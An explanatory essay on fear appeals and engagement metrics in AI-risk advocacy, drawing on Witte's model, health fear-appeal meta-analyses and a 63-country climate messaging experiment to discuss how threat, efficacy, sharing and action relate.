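# Fear Appeals and Engagement Optimization in AI Risk Advocacy

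## What a fear appeal is and the ways it can fail

A fear appeal is a message that describes a threat to persuade its audience to accept a recommendation. Examples include posters of a smoker's diseased lungs and leaflets warning about AIDS or skin cancer. Groups that warn of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence now use fear appeals too. They sponsor videos, train creators of short clips and test which titles get the most clicks. Researchers have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mostly in health, and most of the terms for their effects, including the ways they can fail, come from this research.

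The best-known warning about AI is a one-sentence statement, published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signers the two most cited computer scientists, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not sign. Extinction is the extreme case of an existential risk, a term that also covers a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. People could sign without thinking such a catastrophe likely. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave it a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to Kestin and Soares (2026),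 *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. Some campaigns go much further. Nate Soares also co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the campaign group ControlAI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities.

### Witte's model

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), partly to explain why fear appeals fail. Her *Generating Effective Risk Messages* (1995) divides a typical fear appeal into two halves. The first builds up the threat by conveying its severity (how bad the harm would be) and the listener's susceptibility (how likely the harm is to reach them). The second recommends an action and builds up efficacy. This includes self-efficacy, the listener's belief that they can do what the message recommends, and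 response efficacy, the belief that doing it would work. A sunscreen advertisement can cover all four components by saying that skin cancer kills, you burn easily, the cream is simple to put on, and it protects you.

The Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Risk* has the threat half of a fear appeal but not the efficacy half. Readers learn that AI poses a risk of extinction but not what they can do about it. This omission fits its stated purpose, which is to open up discussion and show how many experts take the worst risks seriously. But Witte noticed that risk messages often lack the efficacy half, and she suspected that this was a main reason why the public reacts badly to them.

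On her account, a listener makes two judgements in order, the first about the threat. If the threat seems trivial or remote, the listener stops there and the message has no effect. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency and the Surgeon General's office told 80 million households to test their homes for radon, a gas that causes lung cancer. The tests were simple and cheap, yet few people responded, because most assumed that their own house was fine and underestimated the harm radon does.

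If the threat does seem serious and personal, the listener asks whether anything can be done about it. Someone who thinks so acts to reduce the danger, for example by buying sunscreen or using a condom. Witte calls this danger control. Someone who sees no way out tries to reduce the fear instead, by refusing to think about the subject, deciding that the message exaggerates, or getting angry at whoever sent it. This is fear control, and it takes the place of useful action, so a person denying the threat of AIDS does not ask a partner to use a condom. The perceived threat therefore determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy determines whether they control the danger or the fear.

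Witte's critical point is where threat overtakes efficacy. A person of middling confidence does more as the threat grows, up to that point, and then gives up. To find which side of it someone is on, she proposed subtracting their total score on threat questions from their total on efficacy questions. In her worked example, a person rates their susceptibility to AIDS at 6 and 5 on two seven-point questions and its severity at 7 and 4, for a threat total of 22. Their answers about the efficacy of condoms total only 7, so the result is −15, and Witte would expect denial or avoidance. If the efficacy answers totaled 23 with the same threat score, the result would be +1, and she would expect the person to take precautions. She advises campaigners whose audience is already past the critical point to talk about what works, because more fear will only make things worse.

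The score is less reliable than its arithmetic makes it look. In two pilot studies with students, Witte first converted both totals to standard scores, so that zero marked the average balance within each group. About half the students would therefore score below zero whether the group as a whole was calm or terrified, and 19 of 39 did in the first study and 67 of 145 in the second. Witte called the results preliminary, and later tests of the wider model have been mixed.

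A second difficulty matters more for politics. Witte's examples of fear control include angry protests by people who live next to a nuclear reactor. But the reactor's safety depends on governments and companies, and protest is one of the few things its neighbours can do about it. The model was developed around condoms and sunscreen, where acting on the danger means protecting oneself. Applying it to a political cause requires redrawing the line between danger control and fear control. Protest against the reactor should count as danger control, but abuse of the person who warned about the reactor should not.

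### Reactance, fatalism, backfire and polarization

That abuse is a sign of reactance. The psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966 that people believe they have specific freedoms, and that a threat to one of them arouses a drive to get it back. As *New Directions in Reactance Research* summarizes the theory, the drive is stronger when the threat is more intense and the freedom more important. Researchers measure reactance as anger plus critical thoughts. In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, viewers reported whether the message "tried to make a decision for me", whether it irritated them, and whether their thoughts while watching were mostly unfavourable. People act on reactance by doing what was forbidden or disparaging the source.

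Witte treats reactance as a form of fear control, but in Brehm's theory pressure triggers it, with or without fear. In *When Visual Communication Backfires*, Bünzli, Dillard and colleagues (2025) showed Swiss adults posters about cutting carbon emissions, with a call to use public transport. When the man in the picture looked angry instead of happy, or was shown from below, viewers felt their freedom was more threatened and were less persuaded. Two viewers can therefore stop watching the same AI warning video for different reasons, one because the subject is unbearable and the other because the presenter is bossy. Toning down the danger might help the first viewer but not the second.

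Fatalism is the belief that the bad outcome will come whatever anyone does. It is easily confused with denial because neither the fatalist nor the denier acts. A survey can distinguish them, since the denier rates the danger low, while the fatalist rates it high and agrees that nothing will stop it. In Witte's terms, fatalism is very low efficacy, and denial is one way of coping with the resulting fear. People can also be fatalistic about a particular remedy. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, describes how industry witnesses presented AI as unstoppable. Senator Richard Blumenthal acknowledged that experts had called for a pause in development, but said, "I don't think it's going to happen." He was chairing hearings on how to regulate AI at the time, so his doubts about a pause did not extend to every remedy.

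Backfire is a change of opinion in the direction opposite to the one a message argued for. Establishing it requires comparing people who saw the message with people who didn't. For example, a warning backfired if 60% of people who didn't see it support a limit on AI development but only 55% of people who saw it do. A hundred furious comments under a video don't establish backfire, because the commenters may have held the same view beforehand and the viewers who didn't comment may have moved toward the video's position. Reactance can cause backfire, but it can also cancel a message's effect and leave opinion unchanged.

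Polarization is a widening gap between groups, either in their opinions or in how they feel about each other. A gap in opinion can widen without backfire. If a warning lifts support from 60% to 70% among Democrats and from 50% to 52% among Republicans (invented figures), both parties have moved towards the message, but the gap between them has grown from 10 points to 18. Dislike between groups can also grow with no change in what either thinks about AI policy. Researchers usually measure it by asking people how warmly they feel towards those who share their view and those who oppose it, then taking the difference. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of American and British respondents, includes such a rating for people on the respondent's own side of an issue.

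### Clicks, concern, support and action

Engagement optimization means choosing the words, images and format of content to get more clicks, watch time or shares. The usual measures are the click-through rate, which is the percentage of people shown a title who click on it, and the viewer-minute, which is one minute of a video watched by one person. Both are popular largely because they are cheap to collect and available within hours.

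Neither measure captures what an advocate ultimately wants. A click shows curiosity, and people also click on things they intend to mock. Concern is measured by asking people questions, such as how likely they think a catastrophe is. Policy support is agreement with a particular policy, and a worried person may still think a ban on superintelligence is foolish. Action means writing a letter, donating or voting. The share of people can fall sharply from one to the next. In a July 2023 poll that Kestin and Soares cite, 70% of American voters agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction. *The Influence of Climate Change Efficacy Messages and Efficacy Beliefs* (Hart and Feldman, 2016) reports that only about 10% of Americans had ever contacted an official about climate change, which had worried people for far longer.

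ControlAI reports that in 2025 it worked on 14 videos with creators who have more than 20 million subscribers between them, and that people sent over 160,000 messages to American and British lawmakers through its campaign. The first figure measures reach and the second measures action, but neither measures whether anyone's opinion changed. A subscriber may never have watched the videos, and one person may have sent several messages. Measuring opinion right after a video can't establish a lasting change either, because of decay, the shrinking of a message's effect over the following days and months.

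Researchers report such effects in two units. A standardized effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers typically vary. In Hart and Feldman's experiment, a news story raised people's confidence in their ability to act politically from 4.51 to 4.87 on a seven-point scale. The standard deviation was about 1.4, so the effect was roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, which most researchers would call small. A percentage-point effect is the difference between two percentages. Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard, and agreement with the extinction statement rose from 93% to 96%, an increase of three percentage points.

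### "AI may kill everyone; write to your representative"

This message is a complete fear appeal because it has both a threat and a call to action, which is a specific step for the audience to take. It is also close to what campaigners send out. ControlAI's *Write to your representative* is an email for readers to copy, with the 2023 statement in the third paragraph and a request for laws against superintelligence further down.

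Advocates don't need to persuade readers that extinction is severe. Witte found that nearly all her students rated AIDS as extremely serious, so she had to have them rank it against drowning, burning and other ways to die before she could see any differences. Extinction leaves even less room for ratings to differ. It is harder to convince readers that they are susceptible. "Everyone" includes them, but "may" covers anything from a few per cent to near certainty, and nobody can point to an earlier case. Many readers will dismiss the risk, as they did with radon. If a campaigner overcomes this with a more vivid video or a more confident expert, the reader will then ask what can be done.

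Self-efficacy, the belief that one can take the recommended action, is the easier belief to build. Almost anyone can paste an email, and 5 Calls' *Support the AI Kill Switch Act* makes phoning similarly easy by providing a script and naming a bill, which would require AI companies to maintain the means to shut down their models. Response efficacy is harder because, for a letter to a politician, it involves two beliefs, which Hart and Feldman measure separately. They use "external efficacy" for people's belief that officials will respond to people like them, and "response efficacy" for the belief that the policy would solve the problem if officials adopted it.

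Their experiment suggests that the first of those beliefs, faith in officials, is hard to strengthen. They gave 1,426 Americans either no article or one of six versions of a news story about climate change. Faith in officials was the weakest belief from the start, averaging 3.28 out of 7. A story in which the government ignored the public lowered it further, and one in which the government listened did not change it. People who held any of these efficacy beliefs more strongly were also more willing to act, but the changes that the stories produced in those beliefs shifted willingness by only about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. In an earlier experiment of theirs, encouraging information raised hope but reduced fear. Both emotions were associated with greater willingness to act, so the two effects worked in opposite directions.

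An AI campaigner also faces a trade-off over what to ask for. A worldwide ban on superintelligence would match the size of the threat, but a reader may well doubt that it could ever happen. A bill about shutdown switches looks more achievable, though the reader may doubt that it would save anyone from extinction. Doubts also compound when success depends on several steps. If a reader gives an even chance to each of four steps in turn (officials listen, enough other people write, the law passes, the law works in every country where it has to), the chance of all four happening is one in sixteen.

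Fear appeals about AI risk face a problem that appeals about sunscreen or smoking do not. A smoker who quits lowers their own risk of lung cancer whether or not anyone else quits. No private act protects a person from a catastrophe that kills everyone, and a law that prevented one would protect people who never wrote a letter just as well as those who did. Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum, whose review of the subject is summarized in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), treat safe AI as a matter of collective action because the outcome depends on the efforts of many different actors. An appeal therefore needs to build collective efficacy, the belief that people acting together can succeed. Even that may not be enough, since a reader can be sure that a million letters would work and still see no reason to write one. Psychologists who study climate behaviour also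 distinguish participatory efficacy, the sense that one's own contribution matters to the group's success, and *Has the COVID-19 pandemic strengthened confidence in managing the climate crisis?* lists it alongside collective efficacy.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that in a British survey from 2019, a large majority already felt unable to influence the development of AI. lgonza (2026), in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, puts the number of emails from the group's British subscribers at more than 10,000 and estimates that they won over five to ten parliamentarians. That is at least a thousand emails for each signature on ControlAI's statement, but meetings with staff won over nearly half of the politicians who had not already backed the campaign. The post comes from a community that, by its own account, collaborates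 with ControlAI, so the estimate is probably not too harsh.

Letters were part of a more successful campaign on climate change. From 2005 the environmental group Friends of the Earth got about 200,000 people to write to their members of Parliament, and the Climate Change Act became law in 2008. The campaign also had a coalition of more than a hundred organizations behind it and a public that broadly accepted the problem, so nobody can credit the letters alone. On efficacy, an AI campaigner can truthfully say that large numbers of letters have been part of a success before, but not that writing will protect the person who writes.

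## Health warnings: what decades of fear-appeal studies show

The long argument over fear appeals began with an experiment on dental hygiene. In *Effects of Fear-Arousing Communications*, Janis and Feshbach (1953) prepared three versions of a recorded 15-minute lecture for 200 high-school students in Connecticut, some of whom served as a control group. Each version gave the same facts about tooth decay and the same advice. The strong version dwelt on pain, disease and damage to the body, the moderate version described those dangers more calmly, and the minimal version hardly mentioned them. The students filled in questionnaires a week before the lecture, straight after it and a week later.

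All three versions taught the facts equally well. Students who heard the strong version rated it more interesting and better made than the other groups rated theirs, but they also disliked it more and complained more about its content. Their dental habits did not change significantly. Students who heard the minimal version followed the advice most and held to it best when the experimenters presented opposing arguments a week later.

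Janis and Feshbach proposed that the strong lecture left students tense and that the advice about brushing did not reassure them enough, so they had a motive to ignore the danger or play it down. *Appeal to fear in health care* lists the defensive reactions they described: letting one's attention wander, turning on the speaker, and avoiding or forgetting the message. Witte's idea of fear control, from nearly forty years later, covers much the same behaviour. The strong lecture did not work, but it did not lead students to look after their teeth less either.

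The simple lesson was that a gentle warning works better than a frightening one. Several researchers repeated the result, according to *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals*, an older marketing article, but contrary findings soon followed. Howard Leventhal and his colleagues persuaded more Yale seniors to get a free tetanus shot with a very frightening message than with a moderate one. For *Fear Arousal, Efficacy, and Imminency*, Chu (1966) arranged talks on the danger of roundworms for 1,204 schoolchildren and counted how many then wanted to take a drug against the worms. More children wanted it when the talk made the harm sound greater or more likely, and when it made the drug sound more effective. *Fear-Arousing Persuasive Messages*, a 1984 review by Boster and Mongeau, covered some experiments that favoured more fear and others that favoured less.

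Janis and Feshbach's own explanation can account for part of the conflict. A tetanus shot takes a minute and deals with the danger, so the reassurance is as strong as the threat. Brushing every day for life is less reassuring to someone who has just seen slides of diseased gums.

### The 2015 meta-analysis

A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies into one average. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) was then the largest meta-analysis of fear appeals. The researchers screened 430 reports and kept 127, which contained 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. They included only experiments that compared a group that received a frightening message with one that received a milder message, a neutral message or none. For each sample, they averaged the measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour into a single standardized effect size. The overall average was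 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35.

An effect of 0.29 is small. It means that the average person in the fear group scored above about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the messages had done nothing. The effect on fear itself was much larger. In the 71 samples where experimenters asked people how afraid they felt, the messages raised fear by a full standard deviation. A message can therefore frighten people a good deal while only slightly changing what they think, intend or do.

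Results also varied between studies far more than chance would produce, and some of the variation followed the content of the message and the action it recommended:

| Kind of message | Samples | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 92 | 0.43 |
| No efficacy statement | 154 | 0.21 |
| Recommends a one-time action | 82 | 0.43 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 166 | 0.21 |
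| Stresses severity and susceptibility | 78 | 0.39 |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 20 | 0.43 |
| Stresses severity only | 125 | 0.23 |
| Stresses neither | 17 | 0.12 |

Messages with a statement about either kind of efficacy had about twice the effect of messages without one. Messages that asked people to do something once, such as get vaccinated, also had about twice the effect of messages about habits such as exercise. Messages that stressed only how bad the harm would be, as the 2023 statement on AI extinction does, changed attitudes and intentions, but their effect on behaviour was not distinguishable from zero.

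These comparisons are between different studies, so they do not prove that an efficacy statement caused the larger effects. Vaccination campaigns differ from exercise campaigns in more than how often people have to act. The 1953 study's topic may also explain some of the trouble with its result. Dental hygiene had the smallest average effect, 0.06, of the ten subject areas Tannenbaum and colleagues compared.

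They also returned to the original question of whether a very frightening message does worse than a moderate one. Only 21 samples included the three or more levels of fear needed to show what happens in the middle. The average difference was −0.05, close to zero, and they concluded that beyond a moderate level extra fear neither helps nor hurts. But the 21 results differed sharply, ranging from +1.06 to −2.58. The lowest came from 59 people in a 1965 vaccination experiment, and the plain average of the other 20 is slightly positive.

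Another reason not to treat the plateau as settled is that nearly all of these experiments showed different messages to different people. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, point to newer work that follows changes in fear within the same person, where the relation is a curve, as the early theorists expected.

Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire and lead to worse outcomes. They tested two versions of the idea that a threat needs an efficacy statement. In the strong version, a threat without one drives people away from the recommendation. In the weak version, it only persuades them less. Messages without efficacy statements still had a positive effect of 0.21, which supports the weak version.

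That finding concerns averages over whole categories of message, and in some experiments the fear group did worse than the comparison group. Janis and Feshbach's 1954 follow-up paper contributes two such samples to the data. Among 80 students low in anxiety, the fear group did slightly worse (−0.14). Among 51 students high in anxiety, it did much worse (−0.68). Samples this small often give estimates far from the true effect, so this is weak evidence that frightening messages put anxious people off. It is still a reason to check the effect on anxious people separately, because an average over everyone could hide any harm to them.

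### The case against frightening people

Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, psychologists who study health campaigns, think researchers ask the wrong question when they average broadly across studies, because in Witte's model the effect of a threat depends on efficacy. Testing that takes four groups, in which the experimenter raises threat, efficacy, both or neither. In *Threatening communication* (2013), they reviewed the studies in earlier meta-analyses, added others, and kept only those that used this design and measured behaviour.

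In the six studies that qualified, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high, with an effect size of 0.31. Raising efficacy changed behaviour only when the threat was high, with an effect size of 0.71, which puts the average person above about 76% of the comparison group. Peters later wrote on the website Sciencer (2016) that the controversy had lasted so long because earlier reviewers had not been strict enough about which studies they included.

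Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018) argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* that confronting people with the harm they are doing themselves changes their behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". According to Malouff's summary of their case in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour* (2018), no convincing experiment shows that fear works on people who doubt they can change, and smokers doubt that they can quit. If both claims are right, government-mandated pictures of diseased organs on cigarette packs are a poor use of the space.

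Brewer, Hall and Noar (2018), in *Pictorial cigarette pack warnings increase quitting*, replied that the pictures do reduce smoking. Part of their evidence is a trial, also described by Noar and colleagues (2020), in which 2,149 smokers carried packs with either pictorial or text-only warnings for four weeks. This is better evidence than a questionnaire after a lecture because the researchers looked at what smokers did in their ordinary lives. But the trial does not isolate the effect of fear, since a picture may also be easier to notice, or more disgusting, than a sentence.

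Much of this dispute is about which studies to count. A strict rule admits only experiments that can test the theory. That leaves six studies, which are a weak basis for advising every health ministry, and two or three new ones could overturn the result. A loose rule admits 248 samples, but most come from studies that weren't designed to separate the effects of threat and efficacy. Neither rule is obviously wrong. The loose one suits a campaigner who wants to know whether frightening messages usually do some good, but the strict one is more useful for finding out why they sometimes don't.

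Behaviour is a harder test than intention, and most studies don't measure it. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour together, arguing that the three agree closely, but only 17 of their samples measured all three. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a recent systematic review, covers 54 articles, 42 of them from 2020 to 2024. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, but only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared two flipcharts about tetanus, one with a fear appeal and one without, and found no difference in uptake.

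The remaining disagreement, over what a threat does when efficacy is low, comes partly from confusing what a message says with what its audience believes. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared messages with and without efficacy statements, whereas Kok and colleagues are concerned with the audience's beliefs about efficacy. A reader who already knows how to use a condom and trusts it to work has high efficacy whether or not the leaflet mentions it. The average effect of 0.21 for messages without efficacy statements therefore combines confident and doubtful people, and it can't show how the threat affected the doubtful ones. By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that a threat does little for people who feel unable to act, but they still disagreed on whether it harms them.

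### Which kind of efficacy matters

Witte held that a warning needs both response efficacy (the recommended action works) and self-efficacy (people are capable of taking it). Bigsby and Albarracín tested this by classifying the messages in 158 comparisons, with 19,736 people, by what they said about efficacy. Fear appeals overall had an effect of 0.31 on intentions and behaviour. The effect averaged 0.35 for messages that said the action works and 0.18 for messages that said nothing about whether it works. Telling people that they were capable of the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with, 0.31 without). Bigsby and Albarracín advise campaigners to always say that the action works.

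The result on self-efficacy is less certain than the result on response efficacy, because two-thirds of the messages didn't mention self-efficacy and only one of the 84 manuscripts varied it on its own. The study is also not an independent check on the 2015 meta-analysis, since Dolores Albarracín worked on both and more than half of the earlier sample reappears in the later one. Even messages that cast doubt on the recommended action had a positive effect, of 0.23. Bigsby and Albarracín suspect that experimenters may write better messages for the fear group than for the comparison group. If so, every average in this literature is somewhat too high.

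They also ran a cleaner test on 19 comparisons, with 2,166 people, from experiments that themselves varied the efficacy information. Everyone saw a frightening message, and people whose message also gave efficacy information were ahead of the rest by 0.79. This exaggerates the gain over saying nothing about efficacy, because some of the others had read that the action was difficult or ineffective, but it is close to the 0.71 that Peters, Ruiter and Kok found with their stricter rule. Chu's roundworm talks followed the same pattern. In the 2015 data, the effect of fear on the children was 0.36 when the talk presented the drug as having low efficacy and 1.71 when it presented the drug as having high efficacy.

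Both camps agree that once an audience is frightened, a campaigner achieves far more by telling it which protective steps work than by frightening it further.

### What carries over to AI

This advice is hard for AI campaigners to follow, because nobody can promise that an email to a legislator will work as confidently as a doctor can recommend quitting smoking. However, fear appeals had larger effects on one-time actions than on repeated ones, which favours campaigns that ask each supporter to send a single email but not those that need supporters to keep acting.

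Most of the evidence is also about topics far from AI risk. About 80% of the comparisons that Bigsby and Albarracín used were on health. Their closest category to AI risk, the environment and society, had the smallest effect of any topic, at 0.06. Tannenbaum and colleagues found a larger effect for a similar category, 0.24, but from only 13 samples and with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45. Their data also include a small 1965 experiment that compared threats to different victims. A threat to the listener's family had a large effect (0.84), a threat to the nation had almost none (0.01), and a threat to the listener had a negative one (−0.52). Each comparison involved fewer than 30 people, so this is very weak evidence. Extinction threatens all three at once, and hardly anyone has tested which of them an AI warning should talk about.

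Tannenbaum and colleagues report the delay between message and measurement for 244 samples. Researchers measured the outcome on the day people saw the message in 194 of these, and waited more than two weeks in only 27. The later measurements did not show smaller effects, but they came from different experiments on different people, so they can't show whether any one person's concern lasted. This matters for AI advocacy because a campaign for a law on AI needs people to care for months or years, while a vaccination campaign can succeed if people act the same day.

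People in these experiments received the whole message because an experimenter gave it to them. Someone scrolling a feed can leave after two seconds, and those who stay are probably the ones who already found the subject interesting. Tannenbaum and colleagues left open how social media would differ from mass media. The participants' average age was 23, and about two-thirds were women, for whom fear appeals work slightly better. Samples of university students showed an average effect of 0.34, and samples of the general public only 0.14, although the two confidence intervals overlap. The cigarette studies differ from an online video in another way, because smokers see the warnings so often. Noar and colleagues estimate that a pack-a-day smoker may see the warning 7,300 times a year, while most people who see a video about AI risk will see it once.

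A less famous result of the 1953 experiment may apply best to AI. The students who heard the mildest lecture were the hardest to talk out of its advice. Chu likewise found that mild talks about roundworm persuaded fewer children but held up better against opposing arguments. Two old experiments with schoolchildren are limited evidence, but resistance to opposing arguments may matter more for AI warnings than for dental hygiene, which has few public opponents. Someone who watches a frightening video about AI can find it dismissed as nonsense in the first comment.

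## Climate doom messages: a test in 63 countries

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than smoking does, because one person's efforts barely affect the danger, most of the remedies are political, and some warnings are about the collapse of civilization. Climate campaigners have argued for years over whether very frightening messages move people to act or make them give up. In 2024 a collaboration of 258 researchers published an experiment in 63 countries that compared one such message with ten other approaches.

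### The argument over hope and fear

*Fear Won't Do It* (O'Neill and Nicholson-Cole, 2009) made the best-known case against frightening people about the climate, and has been cited more than 1,200 times. It found that shocking pictures of disaster attract attention and concern but don't make people feel personally engaged, and may put them off taking part, according to the review *Evolution of the Knowledge Mapping of Climate Change Communication Research*.

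The dispute reached a wider public in July 2017, when the journalist David Wallace-Wells published "The Uninhabitable Earth" in New York magazine. The article described worst-case scenarios of warming and began, "It is, I promise, worse than you think." Two days later Crowder (2017), in *The perils of maximal climate dystopia*, likened it to lying awake at three in the morning and looking for a bright side that isn't there. Reviewers in Science Feedback's *Scientists explain what New York Magazine article on “The Uninhabitable Earth” gets wrong* gave the article a credibility score of −0.7.

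Critics questioned the article's use of fear as well as its accuracy. The climate scientist Michael Mann and two co-authors wrote in the Washington Post that fear does not motivate people and often leads them to disengage. David Roberts, a journalist at Vox, thought it was good if the story had freaked readers out. According to Guernica, by the time Wallace-Wells turned the article into a book in 2019, experts who had accused him of fearmongering were appearing on television with him to support his claims. Their support did not settle the argument between Mann and Roberts, because an accurate warning can still paralyse its readers.

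In *Reassessing emotion in climate change communication*, Chapman, Lickel and Markowitz (2017) argued that both camps had misread the research. Each camp assumed that evoking fear or hope would reliably produce a certain behaviour. In their view, emotions work more indirectly, by affecting what people remember, look up and think about afterwards. The same message can also produce hope in one person, resentment in another and nothing in a third.

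They also examined the evidence that the critics of fear relied on. The 2009 paper rested on studies with fewer than 100 participants. The other widely cited source was a large survey that correlated people's emotions with their views on climate policy, which does not show that making people hopeful would increase their support. Nobody knew whether a reader's fear would fade, turn into avoidance or lead to action over the following months.

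There was also some evidence against hopeful messages. In 2014 global carbon emissions stopped growing for the first time in 40 years, and *A cautionary note about messages of hope* (Hornsey and Fielding, 2016) tested whether this good news would motivate people to do more. Instead, it made readers see climate change as less of a risk, so they felt less distress and were less motivated to help reduce emissions. In the study's data, motivation was closely associated with distress but not with hope.

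That result applies to one kind of hope. A message can be hopeful because it makes the danger sound smaller, which lowers threat in Witte's terms, or because it makes action sound effective, which raises efficacy. News that emissions have levelled off mostly makes the danger sound smaller, so Hornsey and Fielding's result is a good reason not to reassure people but weaker evidence against telling them that their efforts can work.

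### What the participants read and did

Much of this argument was hard to resolve because researchers had tested different messages on different people and measured different things. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven messages and exercises, which they call interventions, in one experiment. They asked behavioural scientists for proposals and narrowed the 36 they received to these eleven by combining some and discarding others. Each intervention had to take no more than about five minutes.

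Collaborators ran the survey between July 2022 and July 2023, mostly through online survey platforms. The analysis covers the 59,440 people who passed two attention checks and a practice task. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the eleven interventions or to a control group that read a passage from Charles Dickens's *Great Expectations*.

About 5,200 people were in the "negative emotion" group. They first rated how hopeful, anxious, depressed, scared, indifferent, angry, helpless and guilty they felt about climate change. They then read an illustrated text, which began by claiming that climate change was happening much faster, and would do much more damage, than scientists had previously thought. It cited the 2022 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body. The text said that readers who worried mainly about starving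 polar bears, melting glaciers and rising seas were "barely scratching the surface", and that far worse could happen before today's young adults grew old. It added that the image of drowned cities had blinded people to other threats, "many much closer at hand and much more catastrophic". Participants then rated their emotions again.

Some of this text is almost word for word from Wallace-Wells. The opening of his book *The Uninhabitable Earth* (Penguin, 2019) has the same sentence about barely scratching the surface, with "a teenager" in place of the young adult. Members of the research team called the book "the archetypal portrait of climate doom" in *Scientific American*. The experiment is therefore close to a direct test of the writing that people had been arguing about since 2017. *The International Climate Psychology Collaboration*, the paper that documents the study's data, reports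 a median time of 213 seconds on this intervention.

The published passage is nearly all about severity and recommends no action. Other interventions contained different kinds of threats. One, called "decreasing psychological distance", emphasized susceptibility by describing recent disasters in the participant's own region, such as Hurricane Harvey for Americans, and then asking people to write about how climate change would affect their family and community. Another described protests that had changed policy and the successful effort to restore the ozone layer, which makes it the closest of the eleven to a lesson in collective efficacy. A third asked people to write a letter for a young child to read in 2055, describing what they had done to protect the planet.

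All participants then completed the same four measures. For belief, they rated from 0 to 100 how accurate they found four statements, such as that climate change is a global emergency. For policy support, they rated nine policies, including carbon taxes and more public transport. For sharing, they said whether they would post a tip on social media about eating less meat and dairy to cut food-related emissions.

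The fourth measure required work. Participants could scan pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid to plant a real tree. Participants could stop at any time, and together they earned 333,333 trees.

### Results on the four outcomes

Belief in climate change was already high, averaging 85.7 out of 100 across the countries. The best intervention, about nearby disasters, raised it by 2.3 points, and the doom text had a smaller effect. Belief rose most among people who had been unsure, partly because convinced people had little room to move up the scale.

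The letter to a child raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. No intervention lowered support on average, but the doom text lowered it among people whose belief in climate change was between 0 and about 65. This is backfire in the strict sense, because the comparison is with similar people who read Dickens. The finding is less certain than the averages because the researchers had to estimate people's initial belief from answers they gave after the interventions, and because average belief was so high that relatively few participants were sceptics.

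The doom text increased sharing far more than any other intervention. It raised people's willingness to post the tip by 12.1%, with a 94% credible region (the range that very probably contains the true effect) from 9.8 to 14.6. No intervention had an average effect nearly as large on belief or policy support. Willingness to share also rose among people who generally did not believe in climate change, some of whom would have been less likely to support climate policy after reading the doom text.

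No intervention increased the number of trees planted, and four appeared to reduce it: the doom text, the nearby disasters, the letter to a child, and an appeal to join fellow citizens in cutting emissions. Two of these four had been the most successful at raising belief and policy support.

### Why shares are a poor guide to action

A campaign using this experiment to choose its message would have picked the doom text if it judged by shares, the letter if it judged by support for laws, and neither if it wanted people to do some work. A campaign that measured only shares would count the doom text as a success and not learn that it was the wrong choice for the other two goals.

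Vlasceanu and colleagues found that people who were willing to share also planted more trees, in the control group and in each of the eleven others. This pattern only shows that people who care about the climate tend to do both, but an organizer who saw it in a campaign's mailing list could easily conclude that getting more people to share will get more people to act. The doom text persuaded more people to share, yet the group that read it planted fewer trees overall.

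Effort is one likely reason, since participants could post a tip with a click, but the number-spotting task took patience over eight pages for no personal benefit. ScienceUpFirst's *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* describes a similar gap in an experiment with 13,000 Americans, where messages strengthened beliefs about climate change but did not increase donations to environmental causes.

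There are several reasons to be cautious about the tree result. The interventions that reduced tree planting were among the slowest, and the tree task always came last, so people who had spent several minutes on a text may have had less patience left for the task. Also, 53.1% of the control group completed all eight pages, so no message could have raised their score.

When the researchers adjusted for how long people spent on each intervention, five interventions increased tree planting, but the doom text did not. Those five were also the quickest of the eleven, with median times from 12 to 80 seconds. This makes it hard to separate the effect of a message's content from the effect of the time it took, and Vlasceanu and colleagues treat the analysis as exploratory.

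*Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta et al., 2025) reports a better test, in which 3,055 people recruited for the same project in six countries did a second task. Participants chose repeatedly between resting for ten seconds, which earned a charity three credits, and clicking boxes quickly for ten seconds, which could earn it up to 20. Working therefore took more effort than resting but no more time. Half of the choices benefited a charity that reduces carbon emissions and half a charity that provides food, so the researchers could check whether a message made people care about the climate or just made them more willing to click.

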